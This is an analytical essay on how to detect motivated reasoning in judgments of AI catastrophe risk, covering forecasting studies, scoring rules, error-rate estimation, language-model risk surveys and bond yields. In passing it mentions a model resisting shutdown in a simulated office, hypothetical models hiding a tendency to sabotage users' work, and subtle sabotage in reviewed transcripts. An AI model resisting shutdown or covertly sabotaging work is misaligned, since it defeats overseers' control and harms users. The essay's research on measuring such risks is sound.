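With real findings about AI, the experimenter doesn't know the correct likelihood ratio. Suppose researchers report that a model resisted being shut down in a simulated office. A worried reader might think this result is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. A sceptic who thinks the scenario was contrived might put the ratio at 1.1. The sceptic may want reassurance, or may just distrust artificial tests. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) point out that the same ambiguity affects research on climate opinions, where people who want only to be accurate may disagree about which sources are credible.

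In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the two sides differed over what counts as good evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One reader commented that this is a general difference in outlook only if the worried group reasons the same way about other subjects. Trusting long arguments only when they are about AI could be special pleading. The same check works on sceptics, who should be equally unimpressed by a theoretical argument that AI will be safe.

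Alarming and reassuring results from the same experiment can also differ in strength. Suppose a test detects sabotage in 30% of dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 3% of safe ones. A report of sabotage then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the model being dangerous. Finding no sabotage has a ratio of about 0.72 (0.70/0.97), which is weak evidence of safety. An unbiased reader should update about seven times as far in log-odds after the alarming result as after the reassuring one.

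Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. By their estimates, a typical person would give the alarming result in this example a weight of 0.72 and the reassuring one a weight of 1.15. An analyst could mistake this difference for a wish to believe that AI is safe, so the alarming and reassuring evidence need to be equally strong.

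### The nearest evidence on AI risk

The adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues is the most intensive attempt to change minds on AI risk. Over eight weeks, sceptics and worried participants read background material, debated and looked for questions whose answers would change their views. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, these shifts are 0.18 and 0.29, compared with an initial gap of 5.8. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the debate.

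One of the best questions in the study was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

This lack of movement isn't evidence of motivated reasoning. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* explains that failing to change one's mind or converge with opponents isn't enough to show it, because people can give contrary evidence its full weight and still have stronger reasons for their original view. The collaboration also didn't compare alarming and reassuring evidence of equal strength.

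It did, however, collect people's own predictions of how they would react, which a later test could use. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who would rise to 3.37% if some event happened and fall to 0.41% if it did not. If the event happens and the sceptic rises only to 1.5%, that is a third of the predicted change in log-odds. One shortfall might be reasonable, since the real report could be less convincing than the sceptic had imagined. But if sceptics regularly moved less than they had predicted after alarming answers and not after reassuring ones, they would be failing by their own standards, and no outsider would have to decide how strong the evidence was.

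A survey at Harvard in March 2026 found more movement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after an event based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions. The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change.

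In their study, Soares and Kestin call the conversation two-sided but acknowledge that the event had one speaker presenting one perspective. The audience was already worried, and nobody heard an equally strong case for reassurance. The study also had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

Responses varied with familiarity with the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Experts may be more resistant to alarming arguments, or they may have already taken those arguments into account. An experiment that compares company staff with outsiders therefore needs evidence that is equally new to both groups.

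Field's survey comes closer to an experiment because it assigned readings at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The fourth, a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but neither the change nor the differences between readings were statistically significant.

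Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If their final ratings varied as much as their first ones, comparing the final ratings of two texts' readers on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing how much each person's rating changed would be more sensitive, but each text had only three or four readers from industry. Field also did not include a text arguing that the risk is low. One participant objected that a text extrapolated naively from a graph. The objection could be motivated reasoning or a fair criticism.

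### An experiment with evidence of known strength

An experimenter can avoid disputes about real findings by inventing the evidence. Respondents might read about a fictional AI model that may have a hidden tendency to sabotage its users' work. They learn that 20% of similar models have it, and that a test gives the right answer three times out of four, whether or not the tendency is present. A random half learn that the test flagged the model and the other half that it cleared the model. The two results are equally strong evidence, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the model has the tendency is 43% after a flag and 7.7% after a clearance.

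Each respondent would also judge a case with the same numbers but no connection to AI, such as a hidden defect in a factory pump. If company staff underweight warnings about pumps as well, they have a general difficulty with probabilities. The experimenter would therefore calculate the difference between a and r for AI, subtract the corresponding difference for pumps, and compare the results across people with different employers, funders and shareholdings.

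This comparison needs many answers. Suppose changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between company staff and academics in how much more weight they give one kind of evidence than the other. The experimenter would then need about 1,660 answers, not counting the pump cases. If each person judged eight fictional models and their errors were independent, about 210 people would be enough.

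Unlike a comparison of risk estimates, this experiment could reveal a shared bias in how people use evidence. If company staff and academics both gave warnings a weight of 0.6 and clearances a weight of 1, their answers would match each other but differ from the known correct answer. The experiment would not show whether their existing estimates of catastrophic risk were too high or too low.

A bias could also disappear because the numbers are clear. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous. An engineer who accepts that a fictional test is 75% reliable might still find excuses to dismiss a real one.

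### Identical methods with opposite results

An experimenter can test for bias by asking people to judge a study's methods while varying only its results. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers agreed little with each other and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own views.

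*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before learning its results, and others rated it afterwards. The first group's ratings served as an impartial benchmark.

An experiment on AI risk could ask respondents to read the methods of an invented trial that tests whether a language model helps amateurs in a laboratory. Three randomly assigned groups would rate the methods: one without seeing any results, one after learning that the model tripled the success rate, and one after learning that it made no difference. Suppose company staff give the methods 4.8 out of 7 without results, 4.9 with the reassuring result and 3.9 with the alarming one. They would be marking the methods down for the alarming result and barely changing their rating for the reassuring one. Everyone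 would rate the same methods, so differences in the methods analysts choose for their own studies could not affect the ratings.

However, a surprising result can be a legitimate reason to suspect a study. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model triples success and a 90% chance that it makes no difference. The reader also thinks there is an 80% chance that the trial is sound. A sound trial finds the truth, and an unsound one is equally likely to report either result. The reader should then think the trial is 88% likely to be sound after a reassuring result, but 44% likely after an alarming one. This gap follows from Bayes' rule, even if the reader has no motive to prefer either result.

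The experimenter therefore has to ask people beforehand which result they expect and, separately, which they would prefer. Celniker and Ditto did this and found that preferences and prior beliefs independently affected the ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues caution that the two may still be hard to separate, since people can believe something because they want it to be true.

### What asymmetry would show about money

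If company staff discounted alarming evidence more than academics did, and expectations, familiarity and performance on neutral topics could not explain the difference, the most likely explanation would be motivated reasoning. The motive might be financial, but staff might also be protecting their pride in their work or their friendships with colleagues. Safety researchers have non-financial motives too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that if safety researchers are right about the danger, they may be among the most important people in history, which could make the belief attractive to them.

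Randomly assigning the evidence does not solve the problem of selection, because the experimenter does not randomly assign participants' employers. According to Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, scholars widely agree that separating motives from prior beliefs requires an experiment that changes the motive itself.

An experimenter could test whether money causes bias by promising a random half of respondents a bonus if the fictional model turns out to be safe. If they discounted warnings more than the others did, that would show that money caused bias in that setting. In Barron's experiment, a bonus had no such effect on beliefs about neutral events, but a single laboratory payment is a poor substitute for a career or a large shareholding.

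An employer may still influence employees who respond equally to alarming and reassuring evidence. An employee who weighs every study fairly can end up biased if the company circulates only reassuring studies, or if the employee chooses to read only those. Another may estimate the risk accurately in private but give a lower estimate in public. The experiment would miss the first problem because the experimenter chooses what everyone reads, and the second because respondents answer anonymously.

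## Scoring judgments against other judgments

Analysts who don't know the right answer can score people's judgments against other people's judgments. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Latent-class models estimate how often each judge is wrong from the pattern of agreement between judges over many cases. With enough cases, these models can separate errors towards alarm from errors towards reassurance. But an AI catastrophe is only one case, and none of the three methods can detect a bias that everyone shares.

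### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes a way to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can settle, such as how many lives an untried policy would have saved. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because the truth is the most obvious answer for both teams to converge on.

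In one of the paper's examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any. Both outcomes are stable, because nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. Answering zero without research stops being stable if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the research, and that careful research leads to the same answer.

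Forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize will report:

forecast = w × own best estimate + (1 − w) × expected average of the others' forecasts

Here w is between 0 and 1, and gets smaller as the prize grows. Karger and colleagues assume that each person's information is right on average, which makes both terms good guides to the truth. Suppose instead that the evidence warrants an estimate of 2%, but everyone has read the same alarming papers and believes the risk is 10%. Both terms and both teams' medians are then 10%, so forecasters who report 10% win the full prize, while anyone who notices the mistake and reports 2% loses money.

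The prize also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the other team's size doesn't help an employee who has seen an unreleased AI model if nobody on that team could have seen it.

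To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that would be known later that month. On the main measure, people who could win a bonus for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those who could win one for matching the real outcomes. Both groups beat people whose bonus depended on a random draw. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, those rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for matching the outcomes.

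The superforecasters were more accurate than the other participants on the main measure, so they were a good substitute for the truth. For AI risk, nobody knows which panel could serve as that substitute. If one panel's median is 2% and another's is 10%, a forecaster who wants the prize should answer close to the median of whichever panel is used for scoring.

In another study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 various policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Their pooled median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. Two teams can therefore agree closely about policies and still underestimate the total, in this case by 26%. One miss does not establish a bias, especially as the forecasters gave a 5% chance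 to more than 450,000 deaths.

### Lower risk estimates from the best predictors

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, and the XPT used it for questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

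Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, compares the best-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group. The table shows the median estimates for both for 2100, where a catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
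| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting events, this is evidence for the lower estimates. Hadshar cites evidence of such a link for short-range questions but says it is unclear whether it extends to long-range ones. Accuracy on the XPT's own short-range questions had almost no correlation with risk estimates, which weakens the case but doesn't refute it. For example, if reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with forecasting skill and −0.4 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected skill to risk estimates, skill would have a correlation of only −0.12 with risk estimates, which is too small to detect reliably among 169 people.

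There are other explanations for superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores. They scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know each other's views, since they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

People may also assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone's guess about the superforecasters' median falls halfway, in log-odds, between their own estimate and the correct figure of 0.38%. Someone who estimates 0.5% will guess 0.44%, and someone who estimates 10% will guess 2%. The first person appears to understand superforecasters much better, but only because their own estimate was already close to the median. This can't fully explain the XPT result, because the best-scoring superforecasters put extinction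 at 0.088%, well below their group's median. But with 16 superforecasters and five experts, a few unusual people could have moved either median a long way.

### A predicted share reported as a probability

One LEAP question, about the share of panellists who would choose a scenario of rapid progress in 2030, also uses other people's judgments in place of the missing answer. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average expert's answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported a predicted share of panellists as a probability.

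The probability a panellist gives a scenario can be far from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 5% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what counts as rapid. The expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. Another panellist, who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, might expect 70% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, which also comes to about 23%. The two panellists would give the same answer even though their probabilities differ by a factor of six.

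The institute corrected the wording in its report and its announcement, but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, the forum writer titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding questions that can be scored. Separate questions would show whether someone expects rapid progress or only expects the panel to believe in it.

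### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks respondents for both their own answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. A respondent's score, with equal weight on the two parts, is:

score = log(actual share giving the respondent's answer ÷ average predicted share) + Σ [actual share × log(respondent's predicted share ÷ actual share)]

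The sum runs over all possible answers, and the average is a geometric mean. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 5%. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. With natural logarithms, the first part of the score gives people who said yes log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and people who said no log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The second part subtracts 0.05 from everyone's score, so the totals are 0.42 for yes and −0.28 for no.

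Honest answers score higher on average because holding an opinion gives people a reason to think it is fairly common. Suppose either 70% or 30% of experts privately believe the risk is at least 5%, and the two cases seem equally likely at first. An expert who believes it takes their own view as evidence and gives the first case a 70% chance. They therefore expect 58% of experts to say yes, while an expert who doesn't believe it expects 42%. If everyone else is honest, the believer can expect 0.07 from the first part of the score for saying yes and −0.22 for saying no.

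Experiments support the claim about honesty. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, respondents said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made such claims less common.

Truth-serum scoring could help detect researchers who privately estimate one risk and publicly state another. An experimenter could survey company staff and academics, paying a random half of each group by their truth-serum scores and the rest a flat fee. If the scoring raised the risk estimates of company staff but not those of academics, the staff had probably been understating their beliefs. The experiment would miss this understatement if respondents feared their employer more than they wanted the payment.

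The truth serum cannot correct an error that people sincerely believe. Suppose the warranted risk is 1%, but 80% of respondents have been misled and say it is at least 5%. If everyone predicts that 75% will say so, the misled respondents get 0.06 from the first part of the score, and those who are right get −0.22.

A later version treats an answer as more likely to be true if it is more common than people predicted. *Surprising Popularity* notes that, unlike a prediction market, this method doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later. It works well when informed people understand a common mistake. If most people wrongly think Sydney is Australia's capital, those who know it is Canberra expect to be outnumbered. The others also expect few people to say Canberra, so that answer is more common than predicted.

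But a close-knit group with a mistaken belief can produce the same pattern. Suppose 30% of a panel puts the risk of catastrophe above 10% and correctly predicts that 30% of the panel will do so. The other 70% rarely meet such people and predict that only 10% will. The average prediction is 16%, so the high-risk answer is surprisingly common, whether the people who gave it are well informed or have only persuaded each other.

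### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of both tests by giving both to each participant from two populations with different rates of the disease.

There are six unknowns: the share of people with the disease in each population, and each test's rate of false positives and of false negatives. In each population, the possible results are that both tests are positive, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The shares of people with these results must add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers and the two together provide six. For example:

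share positive on both tests = d × (1 − m1) × (1 − m2) + (1 − d) × f1 × f2

where d is the share with the disease, m1 and m2 are the rates at which the tests miss it, and f1 and f2 are their false-positive rates.

The multiplication assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Among people with the disease, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same must hold for false positives among healthy people. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists a further assumption, that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which everyone who seems ill is healthy and everyone who seems healthy is ill. To rule it out, the analyst must assume that the tests are better than guessing.

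Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the older test missed 3.4% of cases and the newer one 3.1%. The sanatorium study also included 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture, and the tests missed a similar 3.0% and 3.3% of them.

### Reviewing transcripts of AI behaviour

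The same method could measure directional bias in people who review AI safety tests. Suppose a company reviewer and an outside reviewer each read thousands of transcripts and flag those in which a model behaves dangerously. Half of the transcripts come from ordinary tasks and half from tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. A false alarm is an error towards alarm, and a miss is an error towards reassurance. If the method's assumptions hold, the analyst can estimate each reviewer's false alarm rate and miss rate. Comparing how often the reviewers flag transcripts would show only the difference between them.

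A shared blind spot breaks the assumption of independent errors. Suppose a quarter of the dangerous transcripts contain sabotage so subtle that both reviewers treat them exactly like safe ones. The table shows what the analyst would conclude.

| | True rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous transcripts, ordinary tasks | 10% | 7.5% |
| Dangerous transcripts, provocative tasks | 40% | 30% |
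| Dangerous transcripts the company reviewer misses | 39.5% | 20% |
| Dangerous transcripts the outside reviewer misses | 30.5% | 10% |
| Safe transcripts the company reviewer flags | 2% | 2% |
| Safe transcripts the outside reviewer flags | 8% | 8% |

The estimates fit the reviewers' verdicts perfectly, however many transcripts the reviewers read, so the analyst has no sign that both reviewers are missing far more than the estimates suggest. Adding a third reviewer may not help. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) found that two observers with linked errors looked more accurate than they were, while an independent third looked less accurate. Two reviewers who learned the same company guidelines could therefore make a careful outsider look biased.

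Replacing people with language models makes the problem worse. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that different models share training data and alignment methods, so their errors may depend on each other in any way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this dependence on about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together, the nine provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges.

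Asking one model repeatedly is no better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings, and that ignoring this made the estimated error rates too low. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can also depend on the transcripts it reads, so analysts cannot assume that they are the same for two AI systems. The best remedy is to establish the truth for some transcripts, for example by planting sabotage in a random sample and measuring how much of it the reviewers catch.

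### Why the method fails for a single catastrophe

Latent-class models estimate judges' error rates from how often the judges agree across many cases, some positive and some negative. An AI catastrophe by 2100 is only one case, so asking 1,000 experts whether it will happen is like giving one patient 1,000 tests. If 300 experts say yes and 700 say no, the 300 may be raising false alarms or the 700 may be missing a real danger. Surveying more experts would not settle which, because it would not add more cases.

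An analyst could add other possible disasters, such as engineered epidemics and nuclear war, but there are too few to estimate anyone's error rates. The errors probably wouldn't be independent either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Many people's estimates may therefore be too high on every question or too low on every question.

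### Asking language models for a risk estimate

Language models might seem to be disinterested judges of AI risk because they have no shares or careers to protect. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers one of the AI Impacts questions. Their median probability for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

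The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same human writing. In 18% of cases, their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk writes that their answers are "not independent judgments" and probably reflect training data, including published polls, and developers' alignment choices. If the 241 models' errors were as closely related as those of the nine judges, the models would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. If the literature they learned from had led them all to estimate a 2% risk at 10%, their answers would agree just as closely.

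Developers also have interests, and they decide how to train their models. Kauk found that the odds implied by Chinese developers' models were about 25% higher than those implied by American developers' models, after adjusting for price, release date and other features. If an American model estimated 10%, a comparable Chinese model would estimate about 12%. The difference could come from training data or from deliberate choices, and it doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

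More expensive models also gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Since expensive models tend to be more capable, they may assess the danger more accurately, but they may also be better at reproducing what worried experts have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. If they did, the models would not merely be repeating those numbers, but the arguments people make about AI could still have biased the estimates.

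## Using interest rates and prediction markets as a benchmark

Bond traders seem more neutral than researchers or language model developers, because they lose money when they misjudge the future and most gain nothing if a study concludes that AI is dangerous or safe. If analysts could infer from bond prices how likely traders think a catastrophe is, they could compare researchers' estimates with that figure as well as with each other. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected AI either to transform the economy or to wipe people out. In practice, interest rates are too imprecise to test most estimates of AI risk. A prediction market on extinction would be a worse benchmark, because nobody could collect the winnings.

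### Why doom and abundance both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Someone with a spare dollar can spend it now, or lend it for a year and then spend 1 + r dollars. The later money is worth less for three reasons. People are impatient, they may not be alive to spend it, and an extra dollar will matter less to them if they are richer by then. Lending is just worthwhile when the interest makes up for all three:

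(1 + r) × (1 − δ) ÷ [(1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ] = 1

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. θ measures people's dislike of uneven consumption. When it equals 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and for small numbers the result is close to:

r = ρ + δ + θ × g

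Chow and colleagues use 1% for impatience and 1 for θ in their basic example, which gives these rates:

| What investors expect | Impatience | Yearly extinction risk | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Dangerous AI | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Moderately useful AI | 1% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

Lenders who expect a 2% chance of human extinction each year want about two percentage points more interest, because they might not live to be repaid. Expecting 30% yearly economic growth would raise interest rates far more, because people who will soon be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more.

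As the second and third rows show, a rate of 5% is consistent with both a serious danger of extinction and faster growth with no danger at all, which is a problem for anyone studying bias. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, prove a stronger result for the extreme cases. In their model, "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (an end to scarcity) have identical effects on the price of every asset, because money is useless after either. A low rate is therefore evidence that investors expect neither, but a high rate cannot show which one they expect.

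### Evidence from growth and mortality

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the formula with inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, real rates rose by an average of 0.53 points. If the relationship held so far outside the data, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in rates.

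Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learned that they would live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. However, a person facing an early death can still save for their children, which would be pointless if everyone were about to die.

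The evidence on how fear of nuclear war relates to saving is confusing. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that people saved less if they thought such a war was likely. The paper reports that in American surveys these people saved more.

### Current yields

At the end of 2022, the real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 1.6%. By early December 2026 it was 2.95%, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). The 30-year real yield was also about 2.95% in September, a level investors had not seen in 25 years, according to *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in nominal ten-year yields since February was in real rates rather than expected inflation.

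The new level is high by recent standards, but almost exactly the 3% that the formula gives with no effect from AI. In 2022, the same inputs would have been wrong by 1.4 percentage points, a large error compared with the risks that researchers debate. The worried group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Even if every such catastrophe meant extinction, the risk would be about 0.3% a year if spread evenly over 74 years. Yields would therefore rise by only 0.3 percentage points if all investors switched from the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% to the worried group's 20%.

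Yields move by more than that for many other reasons. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the 30-year yield, before adjusting for inflation, ranged from 4.632% to 5.664% over the previous 52 weeks. A 20% risk concentrated in the next ten years would be easier to detect because it would add about 2.2 percentage points to the yield.

### How yields react to AI news

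Analysts can avoid some of this uncertainty by looking at how yields change when AI news arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared yield changes around these dates with changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

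Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the changes were not statistically significant. If the releases made transformative AI seem closer, yields fell when the formula predicts they should rise.

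One explanation is that investors came to think doom and bliss were less likely. Using a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. That estimate would have had to start at 2.9% or higher, unless other news kept raising it between releases.

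Andrews and Farboodi also found evidence that this cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds both become worthless after doom or bliss, so if only the chance of those outcomes had changed, both prices should have moved by the same percentage. But the ratio between the two prices changed.

The result also depends on which releases an analyst includes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studied 47 models, 23 of them with weights anyone could download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The yield changes in his sample did not clearly depend on whether Metaculus users had moved their forecasts earlier or later.

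Economists have offered several explanations for the fall in yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) call it a puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, their answer is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who already save much of their income, and their extra savings push yields down.

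Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, which is the real short-term interest rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the paper's four measures fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

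### Two models with opposite predictions

Economists also disagree about what rates should do if people expect transformative AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace human labour. In the model, households that own more capital when AI arrives will control more of the AI workers. Capital therefore offers a claim on future AI labour as well as its ordinary return, so bonds have to pay more to compete. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead because they all do the same.

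Maresca took likely arrival dates for transformative AI from Metaculus and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that productivity would then grow by 30% a year. If households receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth, they compete for wealth, and one-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16% before transformative AI arrives. Without this competition, rates are about 3%. The model leaves out extinction, so its high rates come entirely from expected growth and the competition for wealth.

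With Maresca's inputs, the formula gives a one-year rate of 2.8% when nobody expects transformative AI and 3% when households expect it but don't compete. The difference is small because a one-year loan will probably be repaid before the technology arrives. Only longer-term rates can provide much information about events a decade away.

Maresca later built a model with the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards owners of risky assets. If holders of safe bonds expect to lose income, they will save more, which pushes rates down. If AI also pushes rates up, the two effects could partly cancel, and a yield of 3% could be consistent with strong expectations about AI.

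### Objections to using interest rates

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI could make legal advice almost free while land becomes more expensive, and people would still save to buy land. They would also have a strong reason to save for new goods, such as a treatment expected in 2040 that adds decades of life, however rich they will be by then. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise with growth in such a world. One reply in the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* is that most investors who foresee a boom would still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. If so, the objection weakens the evidence from low rates without eliminating it. The objection does not affect the extinction part of the formula.

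Many people could not borrow against a future boom even if they were sure of it. Chow and colleagues reply that in a standard model with borrowing limits, interest rates are lower overall but respond just as strongly to expected growth. People can also react by saving less, which requires no loan, and wealthy investors have the most influence on prices. The point about wealthy investors is less convincing if they mostly own shares while other people hold the bonds, as in Maresca's later model.

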